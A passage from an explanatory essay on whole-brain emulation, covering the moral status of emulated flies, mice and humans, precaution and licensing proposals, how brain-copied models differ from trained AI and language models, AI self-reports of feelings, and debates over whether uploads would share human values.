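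A more serious objection is that caution can also cause harm. Kaczmarek (2026), in *The Moral Status of AI and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that granting moral status to AI too freely is not the safer mistake, because the resulting harms are more likely in the short term. With emulations, one such harm would be to laboratory animals. Suppose a laboratory can test a painful drug on 100 living mice or run an emulated mouse 100 times. If there is a 5% chance that the emulation feels pain as a mouse does, the expected suffering from the 100 runs equals that of five living mice. A rule that treated the two experiments as equally bad would discourage the laboratory from switching to the emulation.

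Because software is easy to rerun, emulation could also cause more expected suffering than that of the original 100 mice. The amounts would be equal at 2,000 runs. Developing the emulation would probably also require experiments on real animals, as Sandberg said in a 2013 talk reported by Gizmodo.

Critics can also say that similar wiring is weak evidence of feeling. Brunton's digital sphinx had a worm's connections but walked like a fly, and Shiu's model omits most of a fly's physiology. Sandberg's exception for countervailing evidence partly answers this objection, but it puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. When a model lacks neuromodulators, learning and any activity of its own, it seems fairer to ask for some positive evidence of feeling first.

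### Proportionate precaution

Like Sandberg, Birch (2025) favours erring on the side of caution, but *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* argues that the phrase is too vague to guide anyone, since it could justify anything from a tiny gesture to a complete change in how people live. Instead of asking whether something is sentient, Birch asks whether it is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither. Something is a candidate if there is enough evidence to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. An investigation priority falls short of that, but further research could plausibly make it a candidate.

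Birch proposes a basic duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering, meaning suffering that serves no defensible purpose or that proportionate precautions would have prevented. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* points out that this duty alone doesn't tell people what to do when they don't know what can suffer. Birch therefore adds that it is reckless or negligent to put a sentience candidate at risk without considering which precautions would be proportionate. He suggests that citizens' panels judge each precaution by four tests: whether it is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, reasonably necessary and consistent with other policies.

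Birch also requires evidence for the particular precaution. He imagines someone who insists that antibacterial soap causes bacteria unbearable pain on Tuesdays but is harmless on Wednesdays. Nobody can prove that bacteria feel nothing, but this person has given no reason to prefer Wednesdays. Similarly, someone who wants to ban fly simulations has to explain why the ban would probably prevent suffering.

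According to SelfAwarePatterns' *The edge of sentience in AI*, sentient AI began to seem a real possibility to Birch when he learned that someone had loaded a version of OpenWorm's worm model into a Lego robot, which then behaved somewhat like a worm. He warns that an emulated animal brain could be sentient without seeming intelligent. He also advises discounting any sign of sentience that a designer may have aimed for. That advice applies to cortex models, whose builders adjust the input until the activity looks realistic.

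Birch has not ruled on the three cases above, but his categories might apply to them as follows.

| Model | Likely category | A proportionate response |
|---|---|---|
| Point-neuron fly | Neither, or at most an investigation priority | Reconsider if builders add neuromodulation, lasting learning and internal states |
| Isolated cortex | Investigation priority, or a candidate if it gains an arousal system | Check for waking-like activity, and require ethical review before adding sleep and waking |
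| Damaged human emulation | Sentience candidate | Relieve or pause apparent distress, and require independent review before deletion |

*The Interests of Digital Minds* similarly calls the lack of agreed criteria for experience "hardly an argument for complacency". That seems right for the last two rows. For the fly, the evidence supports little more than keeping watch.

### The flies of September 2026

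The public had its first real occasion to argue about this after the release of the male fly connectome, when hobbyists made the simulated fly play games and trade cryptocurrency. One Reddit user suggested that they were torturing it, and Mineault replied that "virtual fly brains are not conscious". Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, described a "nagging feeling of wrongness" about the projects and tried to explain it.

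Mineault's reasons are technical, and they are strong reasons to deny that anyone has uploaded a fly. Most of the projects he could check lacked a full loop from sensation to movement, and a connectome leaves out much of the physiology.

The broken loop and the missing details are less direct evidence about consciousness. Bainbridge could not respond to her doctors, and people who are dreaming hardly respond to the world at all, so a broken loop does not rule out experience. Mineault also doesn't say which of the missing details consciousness would need. He is still very probably right that the model isn't conscious. Integrated information theory and Seth's biological view both count against consciousness in any program on an ordinary computer, and Chalmers's replacement argument does not cover a model so unlike a real fly brain. But the reasons Mineault gives don't justify a flat denial.

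Webb mostly agrees with him about the facts. He thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient and doesn't imagine a fly trapped in software. He eats meat, accepts animal testing and would not want the projects to stop. But he is uneasy, partly because the connectome comes from a living animal and he believes the pattern of its neurons captures something essential about the fly. He also worries that it might become the starting point for a future sentient AI, though he admits this is highly speculative.

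The lack of respect bothers him most. If people treat a fly's connectome as a toy, he asks, what will they do with a cat's, or a human baby's? He wants people to start practising respect, gratitude and even forgiveness in very small ways.

Webb's argument about respect resembles an old view, discussed in a passage of Sandberg's paper quoted by Inverse, that animals do not matter morally in themselves and our duties towards them are indirect duties towards humanity. Webb does think living animals matter, but his argument would hold even if no simulated fly ever felt anything, because it depends on the claim that people who joke about simulated flies now will be more careless with simulated mammals later. That may be true, but he offers no evidence for it, and the opposite is also possible. People who hear repeated warnings about models that feel nothing may stop listening before anyone builds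 one that does feel something.

### Rules for emulation research

The Carboncopies Foundation is drafting an ethics framework for whole-brain emulation. Carboncopies (2025) says it started early because AI developers had often considered ethics only after releasing their technology, and because emulation will inevitably involve medicine and patients. The framework covers researchers' responsibilities over time, informed consent, fair access and the effects on society.

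The public overview, Carboncopies' *Ethics Framework*, groups the ethical questions under personal identity, moral status, access and justice, and safety and oversight. It describes the framework as a "living document" open to public comment. Under moral status, it includes the question of whether an emulation functionally equivalent to a brain has interests that deserve consideration. A faulty emulation is by definition not equivalent, so its builders would need separate guidance on when to pause, treat or delete it.

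Birch proposes requiring a licence for companies that try to create artificial sentience candidates, or whose work carries even a small risk of doing so. They would also have to follow a code of good practice that includes openness about their work. He wants the rules to suit the systems that may plausibly come next as well as those that already exist. Licensing could work for a company or laboratory that builds mammal emulations on expensive computers. It would be much harder to apply to the people behind the September projects, who downloaded the fly's connectome for free and ran it at home.

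## How does an altered emulation differ from AI built from scratch?

Birch's licensing proposal would also cover artificial systems that might be sentient but weren't copied from a brain. Most of today's AI wasn't copied from one. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, could run on the same processors as an emulation and hold a similar conversation, but its organisation comes from a different source. To build an emulation, people take the organisation of a particular brain from a scan and inevitably alter it. To build a language model, they choose a general design with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, none of which represents a synapse in a person's brain. An optimisation program then adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well.

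This is why the diary-trained language model described earlier would probably invent a missing childhood memory, while an emulation would either recall it or find it gone. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the diary model to do well on questions like those the diary answers and badly in new situations, because it has learned patterns in the writing but not what caused them. A longer diary would help less than one might expect. Someone who wrote 500 words a day for 50 years would leave about 9 million words, or roughly 55 megabytes of text. Storing one byte for each of a brain's hundred trillion synapses would take nearly two million times as much space. Much of that detail may have nothing to do with memory, but many different brains could still have produced the same diary.

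A heavily altered emulation could make the same mistake. Suppose the scan misses the synapses that stored a childhood holiday, and the builders fill the gap with a network trained to give plausible answers. The emulation will then invent a holiday too.

### From copied to trained

Real systems mix copying and training in many proportions. The table runs roughly from the most copied to the most trained. It includes a model of the human brain that Stanford University began work on in November 2026.

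| System | What comes from brains | What training supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Shiu's fly model | One fly's wiring and its likely transmitters | Nothing (the team set one constant by hand) |
| Lappalainen's model of fly vision | The wiring of the motion-detecting circuits | 734 properties of cells and synapses |
| Eon's virtual fly | One fly's wiring | The control of the legs |
| The digital sphinx | A worm's wiring | The ability to walk like a fly |
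| Wang's twin of mouse visual cortex | Recordings of neural activity | The whole network |
| Stanford's planned model | Scans and behaviour of about 100 people | The whole network |
| Ordinary AI with some brain data | A small part of the training data | Nearly everything |
| Brain-inspired AI | General ideas about how brains learn | Everything the system knows |
| Language model | Only what people have written or said | Everything the system knows |

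The row on ordinary AI with some brain data may be the least familiar. *Human brain data* describes a growing number of studies in which researchers reuse brain scans to improve AI on perceptual, executive or semantic tasks. The scans give the AI extra training data about how people process a picture or a sentence. The resulting system is not a copy of the people scanned, just as a language model is not a copy of the people whose books it learned from.

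### When "copy" becomes the wrong word

Whether a model is still a copy depends partly on what its trained numbers stand for, not just on how many there are. Each of Lappalainen's 734 trained numbers stands for something in a fly, such as the resting voltage of one type of cell. A physiologist could measure that voltage and find that the trained value is wrong. The value is a guess about the fly, like the constant that Shiu set by hand. The weights in the sphinx's decoder stand for nothing in a worm or a fly, so no measurement of either animal could correct them.

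A model therefore remains a copy, perhaps a bad one, as long as its trained parts correspond to parts of the brain and respond to disturbances as those parts would. Whether it counts as a copy also depends on the level of detail. Beniaguev's trained networks, for instance, could preserve the interactions between neurons but not their internal workings. If one large network replaced the whole visual cortex, the model would no longer copy the visual cortex at any level, even if the rest of the model were accurate.

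Uploads need a stricter standard, because a value that is right for people in general can be wrong for the person being uploaded. If an upload had one person's wiring, but a network trained on other people's tissue had predicted the strength of every synapse, the upload would copy that person's connections but lose anything they had learned that left no visible trace in the wiring.

Eon also plans to fill each connectome with "learned neuron models", according to *Upload the Human*, its homepage as of March 2026. The company reports that its AI can already predict neurons' firing from anatomy alone with 70% accuracy, and calls the remaining gap "a data problem, not a science problem". But the page does not explain what the 70% measures. If the missing 30% included whatever distinguishes one person's synapses from another's, more data from other brains would not supply it.

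### Models trained on brain recordings

Several organisations are now building models from recordings alone. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the Stanford team wants to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. Private donors are funding the project. When Chan described it in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026), the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants. Russell Poldrack, a Stanford psychologist, told Chan that the aim is "a large artificial neural network model".

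The participants will do the same kinds of task in two scanners. A very strong MRI machine shows where in the brain activity changes, to within about a millimetre, but it responds too slowly to show exactly when. A helmet that detects the magnetic fields of active neurons shows the timing more precisely but the location less precisely. In the first of ten planned rounds, participants will watch and listen to everyday scenes, direct their attention, answer questions that test their memory and describe what they experienced.

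Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes that a model required to match both kinds of recording, as well as people's behaviour, may describe brain activity in more detail than either scanner can see. The team hopes this detail will rival what electrodes inside the brain could record.

This could work for features that the recordings constrain indirectly, but it seems unlikely to recover the activity of individual neurons. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains more than ten thousand neurons. If they all fire five times a second, the average rate is the same as when half fire ten times a second and the rest are silent. The helmet adds information about timing, and behaviour rules out some patterns of firing, but a vast number would remain. The model would probably produce a typical pattern, much as the diary model fills in a typical childhood.

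The project's medical goals may not need that much detail. Daniel Yamins, one of the Stanford researchers, wants to know where doctors should stimulate a diseased brain to return it to a healthy state. A simulation that correctly predicted the effects of stimulation could answer that question without copying any synapses. The team plans to test its model on conditions left out of its training and to compare it with simpler models.

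According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), Meta, Neuralink and others also released or started building such models in 2026. They are betting tens of millions of dollars that brain models, like language models, will keep improving as they train on more data. That November, Brunton, who led the work on the digital sphinx, and Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

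The best evidence on explanation comes from looking inside a model that predicts well. In *How ‘Neural’ is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) showed moving patterns to Wang's twin of the mouse visual cortex and studied its internal units as a physiologist would study neurons.

In the early layers, Bertram and colleagues found a group of units that stayed strongly active whatever the pattern or direction of movement. The mouse's retina has no such cells. A later stage with feedback loops separated patterns in the way most similar to the mouse. The last stage fits the recordings by combining many specialised feature maps. Units within one map all respond alike, whereas real cells of the same type vary. The researchers conclude that the model predicts responses reasonably well but processes images differently from a mouse, and they call it a "partial digital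 twin". They recommend adding feedback loops to the early layers and restricting the last stage, which would bring the model somewhat closer to a copy.

Models that predict equally well can still differ in what they have learned. Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading AI models that seemed to predict brain activity equally well. Researchers used the models to design images that should make neurons fire at chosen rates, then showed the images to monkeys while recording from their brains. This test revealed differences between the models that the earlier predictions had not. It is a good test for any twin that doctors hope to use for planning treatment, because the doctors would also be trying to control the brain.

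### Can either kind of system testify to its own experience?

A language model can write that it feels lonely because its training text contains many descriptions of loneliness. It would have learned to write such sentences whether or not it felt anything, so they are very weak evidence that it does. When a person complains of a sore knee, a chain of causes runs from the knee through the brain's pain circuits to its speech circuits. A faithful emulation with a simulated knee would complain because of the same chain.

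That doesn't prove the emulation feels pain. If the objections to digital hardware are right, neither kind of system feels anything, and an accurate emulation would complain anyway. But if the hardware is no obstacle, the emulation's words would be good evidence about which experiences it has, much as a person's are. A language model's words would still be weak evidence, because its training already explains them.

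Alterations can disconnect an emulation's reports of its feelings from the processes that produced such reports in the original brain. If a trained network replaces the speech areas, it may have learned what the person tended to say about pain without receiving much information from the pain circuits. An emulation without working neuromodulators might still describe itself as anxious out of verbal habit, although the chemistry of anxiety was missing. In the worst case, builders adjust the emulation until it talks about its feelings as the original did. Birch's advice to discount signs that a designer aimed for would then apply to the emulation as much as to a chatbot.

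Builders could check for some of these faults by silencing the simulated pain circuits to see whether the complaints stop, and by asking about feelings that played no part in the training. Researchers can also change a language model's internal activity to see whether its reports about itself change to match. But a match would show only that the model can report on its internal states, since nobody knows which of them, if any, corresponds to pain. In an emulation, researchers could identify the pain circuits by comparing them with those of living people.

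### What experts expected in 2025

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people, including specialists in digital minds, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters, about digital minds, or computer systems that can have experiences. Respondents estimated the probability that some system of each type could have experiences in principle. They then divided 100% between the possible types of the first digital mind and the possibility that nobody ever creates one.

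| Type of system | Could have experiences in principle (median) | Will be the first digital mind (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Other, such as brain-like chips or quantum computers | 85% | 10% |
| Machine-learning system | 70% | 50% |
| No digital mind is ever created | – | 20% |

Average answers to the first question were five to nine points lower than the medians because some respondents were very sceptical. Respondents favoured brain simulations because copying the detailed workings of a conscious brain seems likely to copy whatever makes it conscious. They thought machine-learning systems were most likely to come first, mainly because those systems are developing so much faster.

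Some respondents argued that machine learning could approximate any computation that experience depends on, including whatever an emulation does. Others thought machine-learning systems might lack the right kind of feedback. In one group of comments, respondents rated brain-like chips above ordinary brain simulations because the chips might reproduce the brain's functions and not merely calculate them. A few people were unsure whether "machine-learning system" included some brain simulations, which is a reasonable doubt because many real systems combine the two.

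The 88% applies to the best brain simulation that is possible in principle. That could be far more accurate than today's models, such as Shiu's fly or a human-scale network with random synapses, so the figure should not reassure anyone about them. The sample also probably leans towards people who find digital minds plausible or important, since Caviola and Saad found many of their respondents through research groups on the subject, and 18 of the 67 specialised in it. The ranking of the types is probably more informative than the percentages.

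The survey's respondents also predicted what AI systems will say about themselves, assuming that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040. They expected only a minority of systems without experiences to claim consistently that they have them, and only a minority of real digital minds to deny having them. But if a billion systems without experiences were running and 5% of them claimed to have experiences, 50 million systems would be making a false claim.

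### Would an emulation share human values?

Some people hope that AI with a brain-like architecture would be easier to align with human values. Eon goes much further, stating on its homepage that "A digital human is aligned by definition." Andregg wrote in the March announcement that a high-quality upload would be "aligned, with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions".

The claim is partly true. Nobody has written down human values precisely enough to program them into a machine, but an accurate copy of a person would inherit that person's values without anyone specifying them. People also have long experience predicting what others will do.

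But an upload would have the values of whoever was scanned, and some people are cruel. Even decent people behave well partly because they depend on others and can't act alone on a large scale. An upload that could copy itself and think faster than anyone else would escape those limits. Andregg also lists being "editable" as an advantage of uploads, but that means someone could change an upload's values. And the phrase "by definition" applies only to a perfect copy. An upload with the wrong setting for dopamine or serotonin might keep the person's memories but be reckless.

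*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* takes nearly the opposite view. It accepts that a true human emulation would be mostly aligned and could be very helpful, but argues that researchers would first have to build many partial emulations. Some features of the brain are much easier to copy than others, so researchers will learn to reproduce pieces of human intelligence long before they can reproduce a person. AI developers could then use those pieces to build more powerful systems. In the author's view, solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad, and a project is far more likely to end up in that range than to finish.

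The essay also objects to filling gaps by training, because it is easier to find a component that works than the one a human brain uses, and easier to test whether a component is useful than whether it is human. Its example is a model that behaves just like a person for 30 seconds but learns by a different method from the brain's, so it slowly turns into something stranger. The fly models show how this could begin, since Lappalainen's training produced motion detectors that did their task almost as well with the direction backwards. A human emulation with a similar error in its circuits for sympathy might still pass every test of competence.

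AI that borrows the brain's methods without copying any particular person has a related problem. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* argues that such systems will have explicit reward functions, rules that score outcomes as good or bad, and that their safety depends critically on how people design those rules. Copying how the cortex learns would therefore not be enough to reproduce what people care about.

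The argument about values is persuasive, and it applies directly to Eon's plan for learned neuron models. A heavily trained hybrid could also be harder to predict than either a faithful emulation or an ordinary AI system. Psychology would be an unreliable guide to it, because its mind would no longer be quite human. Its engineers would know less about its design than about a language model's, because much of the design would come from a scan that nobody fully understood. Language models are also hard to interpret, but their makers can retrain and test them millions of times, which might be seriously wrong to do to a damaged copy of a person.

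The worry that partial emulations will speed up AI has weakened because AI has advanced enormously without copying any brain. It remains because people still learn many things from far fewer examples than a language model needs, and discovering how they do it could help AI developers. The essay's author makes an exception for work that maps the brain's wiring without uncovering how it learns, and thinks such work might even be helpful.

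### Which will come first?

AI built from scratch already matches or outperforms experts at many kinds of intellectual work, while the most advanced emulations still struggle to reproduce the behaviour of a worm or a fly. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. In the 2025 survey, 89% of respondents thought digital minds of any kind were unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Caviola and Saad warn that this may partly reflect confidence that AGI is close and greater uncertainty about when digital minds will arrive, rather than a firm belief that digital minds must come later.

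Emulations would also be expensive to run. A human brain model of the size Zanichelli and colleagues estimate would need about 4,500 to 9,000 of the graphics processors described earlier just for memory. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that emulations would cost tens to hundreds of times more than people for the same amount of thinking, and that the cost gap with AI would be even larger. Even simplified versions are unlikely ever to compete with AI designed for the job. The essay also expresses doubt that emulations would be more trustworthy than AI, or that they would reveal much about human values that researchers could not learn more cheaply from living people and language models.

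On this view, funding emulation now would make AI safer mainly if governments agreed to halt AI development worldwide and the halt lasted long enough for someone to finish an emulation. Without a halt, the first human emulations will probably appear after far more capable AI already exists. That AI could help build them by tracing neurons, designing experiments and finding missing values. It could also make training so cheap that builders fill gaps with trained networks instead of measuring the brain.
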